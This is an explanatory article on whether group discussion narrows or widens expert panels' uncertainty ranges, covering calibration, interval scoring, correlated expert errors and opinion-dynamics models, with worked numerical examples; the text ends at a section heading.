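# Does Group Deliberation Narrow or Widen Uncertainty Ranges in Expert AI Risk Panels?

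## The three ranges an expert panel can report

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government, company or research body asks to estimate something that existing data cannot settle, such as the death toll of a new epidemic, the yearly cost of a type of cyberattack, or the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps someone make a biological weapon. A panel usually answers with a range, and readers take its width as a sign of how much the panel knows. Many panels first deliberate, which means any exchange of estimates or reasons between members before they give their final answers, whether they meet in a room or send anonymous comments through an organiser. Deliberation could plausibly narrow the range, because members who hear the same arguments may come to agree, or widen it, because members who hear of a possibility they had overlooked may become less sure. The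 effect also depends on which range one measures, because a panel can report at least three.

The width of a range matters because people use it to plan. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, retell the case of a large US manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales to decide how big a new factory should be. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. A range can also be too wide to be useful. Hearing that losses will fall between a million and a trillion dollars doesn't help a regulator decide how much to spend on preventing them.

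A range can also mislead readers who do not know what it describes. In spring 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. As Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, the leader of the CIA team on the case put the chance as high as 95%, the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, most people in the room were near 80%, and some were as low as 30 or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about fifty-fifty. The range of figures he heard showed how much his advisers disagreed, but not how unsure each adviser was.

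### One panel, three ranges

An **expert's interval** is the low and high values that one expert gives for a quantity, with a stated confidence, often 90%, that the truth lies between them. **Between-expert spread** is how far apart the experts' best estimates are, measured by the distance from lowest to highest, the standard deviation, or the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the estimates. The **panel range** is the single range that the panel publishes, produced by either a formula or agreement among the members.

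Careful studies record the first two ranges separately. *Health Opportunity Costs* collected a best guess and an 80% interval from each participant, drawing on clinicians and people from health policy organisations. The researchers also recorded each participant's clinical area or organisation so that they could analyse the differences between experts.

A small invented example shows how the three ranges can differ. Three experts, A, B and C, each give a best estimate and a 90% interval for next year's losses from some type of cyberattack, in billions of dollars. Unless the members negotiate a different range, the panel range runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, though many other rules are possible.

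| | Before discussion | Best estimates converge | Members negotiate a joint range | Each member becomes less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 (10–30) | 35 (25–45) | 20 (10–30) | 20 (0–40) |
| Expert B | 40 (30–50) | 40 (30–50) | 40 (30–50) | 40 (20–60) |
| Expert C | 60 (50–70) | 45 (35–55) | 60 (50–70) | 60 (40–80) |
| Width of each expert's interval | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Between-expert spread (highest minus lowest) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
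| Panel range | 10–70 | 25–55 | 30–50 | 0–80 |

When the experts' best estimates converge, the spread falls by three quarters and the panel range halves, but no expert becomes surer of their own figure. When the members negotiate, the panel range shrinks to a third of its former width, but nobody changes their mind. When each member becomes less sure, the experts' own intervals double in width and the spread stays the same. An observer who saw only the panel range would conclude that discussion had reduced uncertainty in the first two cases and increased it in the third, and could not tell whether the members had changed their beliefs or only negotiated the wording.

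Suppose losses then come to 65 billion dollars. The panel range of 10–70 and expert C's original interval would both have contained that figure, but none of the ranges the panel reports after convergence does.

### When a narrow range is a good one

Judging whether ranges are too narrow requires checking how often they turn out right. **Coverage** is the share of intervals that turn out to contain the true value. **Calibration** is the match between coverage and stated confidence, so a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. **Overprecision** is the tendency to give intervals too narrow for one's accuracy. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguished it from the other things people call overconfidence.

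Coverage alone is easy to game. An expert can achieve 90% coverage without giving any useful information by answering nine questions with extremely wide ranges and the tenth with a range so narrow that it misses the answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore state the goal of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecast is. Among forecasters with good coverage, the one with narrower ranges is usually more useful, but narrowing the ranges is not an improvement if it reduces coverage.

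The interval score puts both demands into one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, written for the COVID-19 forecasts that many research teams were then submitting in the United States. For an interval from *l* to *u* with confidence 1 − α, the score is

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

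and lower is better. The first term charges for width. The second is zero if the interval contains the truth, and otherwise grows with the size of the miss. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so every unit of miss costs 20. Take the negotiated range of 30–50 from the table, compare it with expert B's wider interval of 20–60, and let losses turn out to be 52:

- 30–50: (50 − 30) + 20 × (52 − 50) = 60
- 20–60: (60 − 20) + 20 × 0 = 40

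The wider interval scores better. If losses had been $45 billion, the narrower one would have scored better, with 20 against 40. A miss of $1 billion is enough to cancel the narrower interval's advantage in width.

Because of the factor 2/α, experts minimize their expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Lowering the bottom end of a 90% interval by one unit always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 20 if the truth lies below the new bottom end. This reduces the expected score as long as the expert thinks there is more than a 1-in-20 chance that the truth lies below the interval. The benefit ends at the expert's own 5th percentile, which is where the bottom of a central 90% interval belongs. The same reasoning applies to the top end.

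The score also penalizes a fault that average coverage doesn't reveal. Gneiting and Raftery compared methods of setting 95% intervals on a simulated series, with 100,000 forecasts for each method. Two methods had almost identical coverage, 95.01% and 94.98%. The second had a smaller average width, 3.79 against 4.00, but scored worse because it achieved that width by shrinking the interval to a single point exactly when the next value was hardest to predict. A panel could similarly give wide ranges on routine questions and narrow ones on the question that matters, and its overall coverage would still look fine.

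### How narrow experts' intervals are

People's intervals are usually much too narrow. McKenzie and colleagues note that in earlier studies 90% intervals typically contained the truth between 30% and 60% of the time. To test whether expertise helps, they asked 40 questions of 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a negligible difference. On questions about quantities such as enrolment, the experts did somewhat better, at 43% compared with 36%.

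The percentages were nearly tied because two effects roughly cancelled, and this bears on every panel. The experts' intervals were better centred on the truth, which raises coverage, but they were also narrower, which lowers it. The experts used their extra knowledge to give tighter intervals. A second group of students, asked to predict these results, expected the experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time. Readers of a panel's report may well make the same mistake.

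The wording of the question also affects the ranges people give. Soll and Klayman (2004), as restated in *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), compared two ways of eliciting an 80% interval. Some people gave a single range, while others gave one value that they were 90% sure lay below the truth and another that they were 90% sure lay above it. The two requests are logically equivalent, but the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the paired values 57%. In some of their data the intervals were only 40% as wide as calibration required. The confidence level requested, however, can have little effect on width. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for the duration of a task whether the instructions called for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Anyone who compares a panel's intervals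 before and after discussion therefore has to keep the wording of the question the same, or the wording may account for the change.

Forecasts about an unfolding crisis are closer to what risk panels do than quiz questions are. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports the 75% intervals that 140 UK epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians gave in April 2020 for four outcomes by the end of that year. The truth fell inside the intervals of 36% of experts for UK deaths, 40% for UK infections, 42% for the worldwide fatality rate and 57% for the UK fatality rate. Calibrated experts would have been right on an average of three of the four questions, but these experts averaged 1.8. The result for UK deaths is the worst and also the firmest, because only the death count came from official records.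 The researchers had to derive the other three "true" values from a modelled fatality rate. Laypeople did far worse, and even among those with the best numerical skills, at most 27% gave an interval that contained the truth on any one question.

Estimating a second time does not by itself fix intervals that are too narrow. In the experiments of *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), people estimated the same quantities twice, and their 90% intervals contained the truth about 30 to 35% of the time on each attempt. AI forecasters' intervals are also too narrow, though less so. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), the best model's 90% intervals covered 79.1% of outcomes.

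Experts therefore usually enter a discussion with intervals that are too narrow. If discussion widens them, that will often be an improvement, even if the result looks indecisive. Narrower intervals help only if discussion also moves the best estimates closer to the truth by enough to make up for the lost width.

### Ranges around a probability

All of this assumes that the panel is estimating a quantity, such as losses in dollars, whose actual value will eventually be known and can be checked against the range. Many statements about AI risk instead give a range for the probability of a single event, such as "a 5–15% chance of catastrophe". The outcome will show only whether the catastrophe happened, not a probability that can be checked against the range.

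A panel's range may be the spread between experts, as in the Abbottabad meeting, where the most optimistic member gave 5% and the most worried gave 15%. It may also describe one person's state of mind. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes a forecaster whose belief is itself vague, and who can be no more exact than "60 to 80% chance of rain", from one whose sources conflict, such as weather stations whose data imply different probabilities. A stricter reading, as in *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021), treats the range as an offer to bet. Someone who announces 5–15% will pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event occurs, and will sell such a ticket for 15 cents or more, but makes no commitment to buy or sell at prices in between.

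Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that a range of this kind should affect a decision. They imagine two urns that look the same from outside, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. A person who picks an urn blindly has an equal chance of getting either, so the chance of winning is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. They argue that an adviser who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible should likewise say 60%, and that a decision-maker who gets only the range will have to act as if some single figure were right anyway. Most people resist this reasoning. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, a preference Friedman and Zeckhauser consider inconsistent. But the 60% depends on weighting the two figures equally, and a panel member who cannot say how plausible 40% is compared with 80% has no weights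 for calculating a single figure.

A range can show how far an estimate might move when new information arrives. Two panels may both put a risk at 10%, but one has studied it for years and expects to say 10% next year, while the other is waiting for test results that could move its figure to 2% or 30%. If the decision has to be made today, the two reports are equivalent. If it can wait for the tests, the second panel's range is a reason to wait. A panel that gives such a range should state which evidence would move its estimate and by how much.

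Testing these ranges is much harder than testing ranges for quantities. If the catastrophe does not occur, that outcome favours someone who said 5% over someone who said 15% by a ratio of only 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.1 to 1. It also cannot show that 5–15% was too narrow or too wide, since a range of 1–40% fits it just as well. This is because calibration is a property of a set of predictions, as Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Of a hundred events to which a forecaster gives 60%, about sixty should happen, and no single one of them shows whether the forecaster was right. Likewise, of a hundred events rated at 5–15%, between five and fifteen should happen. But a range from 0 to 100% always passes that test, so a set of ranges needs a check on width too.

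Where the outcomes of many similar events are known, the widths of ranges carry some information about accuracy. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies, and put bounds around each judgement. Judgements with narrower bounds were more accurate on average. There is no comparable set of outcomes for catastrophes or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a one-time event on which nobody has a track record, and warns that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to it. Researchers can still observe whether discussion narrows or widens a range around the probability of such an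 event, but they have to infer from other kinds of questions whether the change was an improvement.

### The range that measures only sampling

Surveys of experts often report a fourth range, a confidence interval around the average answer. It can be mistaken for one of the other three, but it measures sampling error, which is how much the mean would vary if someone surveyed a fresh group from the same population. Suppose a hundred experts' best estimates of the cyberattack losses average $40 billion, with a standard deviation of $20 billion. The usual 95% confidence interval for their mean is 40 ± 1.96 × 20/√100, or roughly $36 billion to $44 billion. With four hundred experts who disagree just as much and are each just as unsure, it is roughly $38 billion to $42 billion. The interval narrows only because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion among people of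 this kind.

The ranges are easy to confuse because they share a name. McKenzie and colleagues, like Recchia and colleagues, use "confidence interval" for the ranges that individual people give, and Recchia's team warns readers that this differs from an interval computed from observed data. Their survey also shows the limits of computed intervals. The median expert in April 2020 expected 30,000 UK deaths from COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the official count was 75,346. Surveying a thousand more experts from the same professions, recruited the same way, would probably have given a more precise median that was still near 30,000, because most of the experts shared the error.

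Sampling intervals are appropriate for some purposes, such as checking whether the averages of two separate groups really differ. After a discussion, even that use becomes doubtful, because the formula assumes that every answer is independent, and ten people who have spent a day persuading one another no longer give ten independent answers. Their estimates will often be closer together too, which reduces the standard deviation and makes the computed interval even narrower.

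## What discussion does to each expert's own range

Panel members usually revise their uncertainty intervals during a discussion. In most laboratory experiments, people are more confident after discussion than before, whether or not their estimates have improved. The clearest exception is a workshop in New Zealand, where experts on coastal ecosystems gave wider intervals after a discussion than before it.

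### Why people leave a discussion surer

Discussion can narrow an expert's range partly because the expert hears more reasons, and more information can raise confidence without improving judgement. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while the share of correct answers went from 26% to 28%.

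In a discussion people also have to give reasons, and this seems to matter more than hearing them. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence*, ran three studies of people who talked with others before making a final decision alone. When the decisions were sports predictions, talking raised confidence but not accuracy, and people's confidence was no better a guide to which of their predictions were right. Contrary arguments did little to change participants' choices or make them less sure, though they should have done one or the other if participants were using conversation to collect information. Even participants whose partners all disagreed with them often kept their choice. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people mainly use conversation to build a justification for what they already think. Their third study gave this some support, since people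 who built a case for their position without talking to anyone also became more confident.

The reasons people offer are also one-sided. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, cites a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which the experimenters never saw anyone volunteer information that went against their own preferred outcome. A panel's organisers cannot rely on a list of pros and cons to correct this. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people were less overconfident when they listed reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one, but later researchers have had difficulty reproducing the effect.

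People also treat agreement as evidence, and they are right to do so if the others reached their views independently. Suppose three people consider a question with two possible answers that looked equally likely at the start. Each has seen different evidence, and each now gives the same answer a 70% chance. The odds of 7 to 3 multiply, giving (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so together they should be about 93% sure. If all three have read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should still be 70% sure.

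People's confidence does not distinguish these two cases well. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, argues that confidence tracks how widely others share an answer, not whether the answer is correct. He paired up people who never interacted and took the more confident member's answer on each question. This alone reproduced the advantage that real pairs have over individuals. The method works when most people get a question right, because the widely shared answer is then the correct one. On a question that most people get wrong, the more confident member will often be wrong too.

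In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked participants to estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some sets of opinions were independent, while others were dependent and so agreed more closely. Participants were more accurate after seeing independent opinions but more confident after seeing dependent ones. Yaniv and colleagues (2008) reported in an earlier conference abstract that this happened even though participants knew how each set of opinions had come about.

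Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, found a flaw in that design. The dependent opinions were also closer to the participant's own first estimate, so either feature could have raised confidence. They added a condition in which the opinions agreed with one another but were far from the participant's estimate. The difference in accuracy did come from whether the opinions were independent, but confidence depended mostly on how close they were to the participant's first estimate. This suggests that panel members gain more confidence when they find that colleagues share their starting view than when they find that colleagues agree with one another on something else.

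Repetition adds to the problem. Yousif et al. (2019) found that people gave as much weight to a false consensus, in which several voices repeat one original source, as to a true one with several sources, even immediately after saying that a true consensus was more believable. Discussion encourages repetition because groups tend to talk mostly about facts that everybody knows. Collins describes an experiment by Stasser and Titus in which groups chose a student president. When every member had all the information, groups picked the best candidate 83% of the time. When the researchers split up the information so that each member's share favoured a weaker candidate, groups rarely picked the best one, although their members together knew enough to do so.

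### How much double counting costs

To calculate the size of the error, suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, the errors are identical. Experts who trained in the same field, read the same studies or have just spent a day talking will have correlated errors.

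The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and therefore its variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

When ρ = 0, this reduces to σ²/*n*, the formula for independent estimates. A panel member who treats every colleague's agreement as independent evidence is in effect using that formula.

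For five experts with ρ = 0.6, the true variance of their average is σ² × 3.4/5 = 0.68σ², a standard deviation of 0.82σ. A member who assumes the estimates are independent calculates a variance of 0.2σ², a standard deviation of only 0.45σ. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so this member reports ±0.74σ when the correct interval is ±1.36σ. The reported interval extends only 0.89 true standard deviations either side, so it contains the truth about 63% of the time.

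Larger panels make the mistake worse. The table assumes that each expert's own 90% interval is well calibrated and $20 billion wide, as in the cyberattack example, and that ρ stays at 0.6.

| Experts | Correct width of the average's 90% interval ($ billion) | Width if one assumes independence ($ billion) | Actual coverage of the narrower interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 81% |
| 5 | 16.5 | 8.9 | 63% |
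| 10 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 48% |
| 20 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 36% |

The correct width hardly changes after the first few experts, because the variance of the average can never fall below ρσ². With this correlation, twenty experts are barely more informative than five, but the mistaken width keeps shrinking as experts are added.

Correlated errors are also hard to detect from the estimates, because experts who share errors give similar estimates. The expected variance of the estimates around their own average is σ²(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.6 the typical spread is 37% smaller than it would be among independent experts of the same ability. This closeness makes the experts look accurate. Someone who judged the size of the experts' errors from that spread and assumed independence would report an interval of about ±0.47σ, which contains the truth 43% of the time. An ordinary confidence interval around a survey average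 is calculated this way.

The formula doesn't account for differences in experts' ability, or for real errors being extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts. It also assumes ρ is known, although nobody can measure this correlation from a single question. A panel could estimate it from past questions with known answers, but panels on new risks rarely have such questions.

### What can make an expert less sure

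An expert's range can widen when a colleague mentions a possibility the expert had not considered. Suppose expert A's 90% interval for cyberattack losses is 10–30 billion dollars, centred on 20. A colleague then points out that attackers might hit a payment network that A had left out, in which case losses would be around 60 billion, with the same margin of error. If A gives this a 20% chance, A's new 90% interval runs from about 11 to 64 billion, which is more than twice as wide, even though A has learned something true and useful.

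The effect depends heavily on how likely the new possibility seems. If A gives the attack on the payment network only a 4% chance, the new interval is about 10–34. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, so nearly all of a 4% catastrophe falls outside it. An expert can therefore take a warning about a rare disaster seriously and still report almost the same interval. A panel will see the change only if it asks about the disaster separately.

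A credible dissenter gives an expert a different reason to doubt their own range. In the same example, expert A's interval was 10–30 and expert C's was 50–70, so at most one can contain the truth. If both intervals were right and the experts' errors were independent, the difference between their best estimates would have a standard deviation of about 8.6 billion dollars. A difference of 40 billion would be almost impossible, so at least one expert must be overprecise. Unless A has a good reason to think that only C is overprecise, A should widen their own interval. The gap would be even more surprising if their errors were correlated, because experts who share errors should be closer together. Heath and Gonzalez's participants show that people often don't follow this logic when they are outnumbered, and a lone dissenter on a panel may have even less effect on a confident majority.

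Discussion can also reveal that members were answering different questions. This happened in the New Zealand workshop, which Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) report in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*. The researchers first interviewed local experts individually about threats to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and biodiversity in two bays. Each expert ranked up to five threats and gave a best estimate, a minimum and a maximum for the impact of each, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (people could no longer enjoy the benefit at all). At the workshop, facilitators showed the combined results and prompted members to defend their views. Each member then filled in a new form without discussion. Fourteen experts answered both times.

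The discussion showed that experts had been using different names for the same threat. Some had listed agriculture and others forestry or land clearing, but many were worried about the silt that these activities wash into the sea. They agreed to score sedimentation directly. Recreation experts, who had not considered activities on land important, added sedimentation to their top five after hearing from the fisheries and biodiversity experts.

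The experts' intervals widened on average in all four fields, by 0.09 (shellfish farming) to 0.16 (biodiversity) on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals narrowed in only seven of the 52 before-and-after comparisons. The experts' best estimates also moved closer together. Singh and colleagues attribute the agreement to clearer terms and the softening of extreme views, and the wider intervals to experts having to reassess their judgements in front of others.

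This is the best evidence that discussion can widen experts' intervals, but it is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. The researchers acknowledge that, without a control group, the experts may have become less sure simply because they had more time to think. The 52 comparisons came from 14 people, only two of them fisheries experts. Experts also chose their own confidence level, with a minimum of 50%, but the analysis compared the raw lengths of the intervals. An expert who widened an interval and also became more confident that it contained the truth would count as less sure. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes how to avoid this by rescaling every interval to the same confidence level. Under its rule, an interval that reaches 10 units either side of the best estimate at 50% confidence becomes one that reaches 16 units at 80%.

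Singh and colleagues also say that the workshop reduced overconfidence, which is plausible given how narrow experts' intervals usually are. But nobody knows the true impact of these threats on the bays, so they could not check whether the wider intervals contained the true value more often.

### Narrower intervals, better estimates and better coverage

Reports on group judgement often run together three results: members' intervals got narrower, their best estimates got closer to the truth, and their intervals contained the truth more often. Any of these can happen without the others. Coverage depends on the width of the interval relative to the size of the error. If an interval extends a distance *h* either side of the estimate and the estimate's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then

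coverage = 2Φ(*h*/*s*) − 1

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If discussion cuts both the error and the interval by the same proportion, coverage stays exactly where it was.

In a hypothetical panel, five experts give 90% intervals that contain the truth only 45% of the time, a typical figure in studies of individual intervals. Each expert then moves to the group's average estimate. With ρ again at 0.6, their errors shrink by 18%. If they also narrow their intervals by 18%, coverage stays at 45%. If they narrow them by 55%, as the formula for independent estimates suggests, coverage falls to 25%. To reach 90% coverage, they would need to make their original intervals more than twice as wide, even though their estimates have improved.

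Sniezek and Henry (1989) found that discussion left coverage roughly unchanged. They asked people for 99% intervals for the number of Americans who die from each of 15 causes, first as individuals and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate and gave narrower intervals but, according to Collins's summary of the results, were about as overprecise as individuals. The participants were very pleased with the results, and 98% believed that their group's judgements were in the more accurate half of all groups.

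Confidence can even rise most where accuracy improves least. *Multiple Team Membership, Performance, and Confidence in Estimation Tasks* (2021) compared people's errors and confidence before and after they made estimates in groups, and sorted the results by group accuracy. The table gives the changes for people who stayed in one group, measured on the study's own scales.

| Error of the group | Fall in members' error | Rise in members' confidence |
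|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.6 | 3.8 (not statistically significant) |
| Average | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| High | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | 17.5 |

Members of the most accurate groups learned the most but became hardly more confident, while those in the least accurate groups learned little or nothing but became much more confident. If experts behave the same way, a sharp rise in confidence after a discussion doesn't show that the discussion went well.

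The evidence on best estimates is more favourable to discussion, though it depends on what discussion is compared with. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) found that discussion produced more accurate estimates and more agreement than people reached independently. In *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* (1982), 324 students worked on four problems in groups of 3, 7 or 11, giving one another spoken or written feedback over three trials. Averages of estimates from randomly chosen individuals were somewhat more accurate than either kind of group. Averaging already cancels much of the individual error, so discussion is worthwhile only if it improves on a simple average.

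Groups can also understate their confidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (2021) tested how closely real groups follow the best rule for combining votes, which weights each member's vote by the logarithm of their odds of being right. This is the rule that turned three independent 70% judgements into 93%. Real groups used members' confidence roughly as the rule does, but they gave the most confident members less influence and tended to understate the confidence of the group as a whole. They were choosing between fixed answers, and their members' votes carried separate information, so it would be risky to expect the same restraint from a panel whose members all know the same studies.

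Training and practice may also help. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together cut this to 1 point. But the forecasters gave probabilities for events rather than ranges for quantities. They also answered many questions whose outcomes soon became known, feedback that members of a panel on a new risk rarely get.

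### When discussion improves the estimates

Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise Teamwork*, studied 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams to find out what separates useful discussions from harmful ones. As Silver and Mellers explained to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, participants first answered questions such as the diameter of Neptune or the population of Madagascar on their own and said how confident they were. They then talked with their small group for two or three minutes and gave new estimates, which did not have to agree. The researchers compared the average of each group's estimates before and after discussion, which is a harder test than comparing a group with a typical member.

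Groups became more confident about 90% of the time, but their average answer improved only about 55 to 60% of the time. Before the discussion, participants expected it to help, and afterwards they believed it had. Silver and Mellers call this the "illusion of effective discussion".

The best predictor of improvement was whether the members who knew more were also more confident before the discussion. Silver and Mellers call this collective confidence calibration. It describes the group, not how well calibrated any one person's intervals are, so a group can have it even if everyone is wildly overconfident, as long as the more accurate members are more confident than the less accurate ones. It matters because people who cannot tell who knows the answer tend to follow whoever sounds surest, which helps if that person does know more. The measure predicted improvement even after the researchers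 controlled for the group's initial knowledge. Groups that could correctly name their most knowledgeable member also tended to benefit.

The formula for correlated errors shows why the overall improvement rate was so modest. Silver points out that when people listen to one another, their errors become correlated. Suppose that before a discussion five people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, so the variance of their average is 0.36σ². If the discussion raises the correlation to 0.6 and the members become no more accurate individually, the variance of their average rises to 0.68σ². Each member's typical error has to fall by about 27% to make the average as accurate as it was before. If errors fall by less than that, every member becomes more accurate but the panel's average gets worse. A group can achieve a 27% reduction if a knowledgeable member teaches the rest, but not by following the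 loudest voice for two or three minutes.

*Wise Teamwork* measured confidence in an answer, not the width of intervals, so it does not show what happened to coverage. It does show that improvement depends on whether the more accurate members are also more confident. Organisers could check this before a discussion by asking for private estimates with confidence ratings and testing the same people on similar questions with known answers. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (2025) reviews later work and finds the same condition, adding that groups can also improve when knowledgeable members share what they know.

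The width of an expert's interval may be a better guide to the accuracy of their estimate than their manner or reputation. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether research findings would hold up and gave intervals before any discussion. For every 10 points of extra width, the best estimate was about 2.4 points further from the correct answer on a 100-point scale. Participants' ratings of their own expertise on each claim had a much weaker link with accuracy, and that link was not quite statistically significant. But the link with width disappeared when the researchers averaged each person's answers. People were more accurate on the claims where their intervals were narrower, but people who usually gave narrow intervals were not more accurate overall. A panel should therefore pay more attention to a member who is unusually sure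 by their own standards than to one who is always sure.

The confidence people gain from working together also affects how they use later evidence. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Minson and Mueller (2012) in which individuals and pairs made estimates, then revised them after seeing other people's. Pairs gave the outside estimates less weight than individuals did because they were more confident in their own, although their initial estimates were not significantly more accurate. If the pairs had yielded to the outside input, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate. An expert who gets new test results after a panel has met may likewise adjust their interval less than they would have before the meeting.

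## When discussion draws estimates together and when it drives groups apart

Discussion also moves experts' best estimates, which changes the spread between experts. Within a single group, the estimates usually end up closer together, whether or not the group's average moves closer to the truth. But groups that discuss a question separately can finish further apart than they began.

### How averaging shrinks the spread

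In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own. If *x*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s estimate in round *t*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, then

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *a*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *a*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

where each person's weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

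Suppose a fourth expert, D, joins the three on the invented cyberattack panel and estimates losses of 100 billion dollars. Each expert gives 40% of the weight to their own estimate and 20% to each of the other three. Expert A's new estimate is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 48 billion dollars.

| | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 | 48 | 53.6 |
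| Expert B | 40 | 52 | 54.4 |
| Expert C | 60 | 56 | 55.2 |
| Expert D | 100 | 64 | 56.8 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Spread (highest minus lowest) | 80 | 16 | 3.2 |

The spread falls by four fifths in each round, although the members learn nothing about cyberattacks except what the others think. The average stays at 55 because every member has the same influence.

If D chairs the panel, the others may defer. Suppose A, B and C each give 40% weight to their own estimate, 40% to D's and 10% to each of the other two, while D gives 70% to their own and 10% to each of the others. The estimates still converge, but on about 74, because D's opening estimate has a weight of four sevenths in the final one. The same four people with the same evidence could therefore agree on 55 or on 74, and the near-zero spread would look equally reassuring in both cases.

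In this model, a group can reach agreement with very little contact. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, state that a group will converge from any starting point if, for every two members, there is some person to whom both give weight. Real experts often stop short of full agreement, and Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's variation allows for this by letting people keep some weight on their first estimate throughout. In a four-person example, opening positions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75, which reduces the spread from 60 to 15.

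### What happens when people ignore distant estimates

Both models assume that people keep listening to colleagues whose estimates are far from their own. Hegselmann and Krause also studied a rule under which each person averages only the estimates within a fixed distance of their own.

If the four experts have a limit of 25 billion dollars, A listens to B, B listens to A and C, and C listens to B. Their estimates move to 30, 40 and 50 in the first round, and all reach 40 in the second. D has nobody within range and stays at 100. Further rounds would not change any of these estimates.

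Adding a fifth expert who starts at 80 prevents the split. That person is within range of both C and D, so the two sides can influence each other indirectly, and after five rounds all five experts agree on 60. Under this rule, whether a panel splits can depend on whether the organisers happened to invite someone with an intermediate view.

Hegselmann and Krause simulated the rule with 625 people whose opinions started at random points between 0 and 1. When the limit was 0.01, so that people listened only to opinions within 0.01 of their own, 38 separate opinions remained. At 0.15 the population ended in two camps, and at 0.25 it reached consensus. The two camps form because people at the extremes hear only from one side and move inwards. They gather into clusters, which draw in people from thinly populated areas nearby. Eventually the gap between clusters becomes wider than the limit, and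 if everyone has the same limit, it never closes.

The evidence is mixed on the rule's assumption that people give less weight to answers further from their own. *Crowd control* reports experiments in which people estimated large quantities and then saw other people's answers. Participants gave those answers more weight when they were further from their own. Several earlier studies had found the same, but two had found that people discount advice very far from their own view. Experts with a published position to defend may discount such advice more than participants guessing at a quantity, though these experiments did not test that.

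### Group polarization

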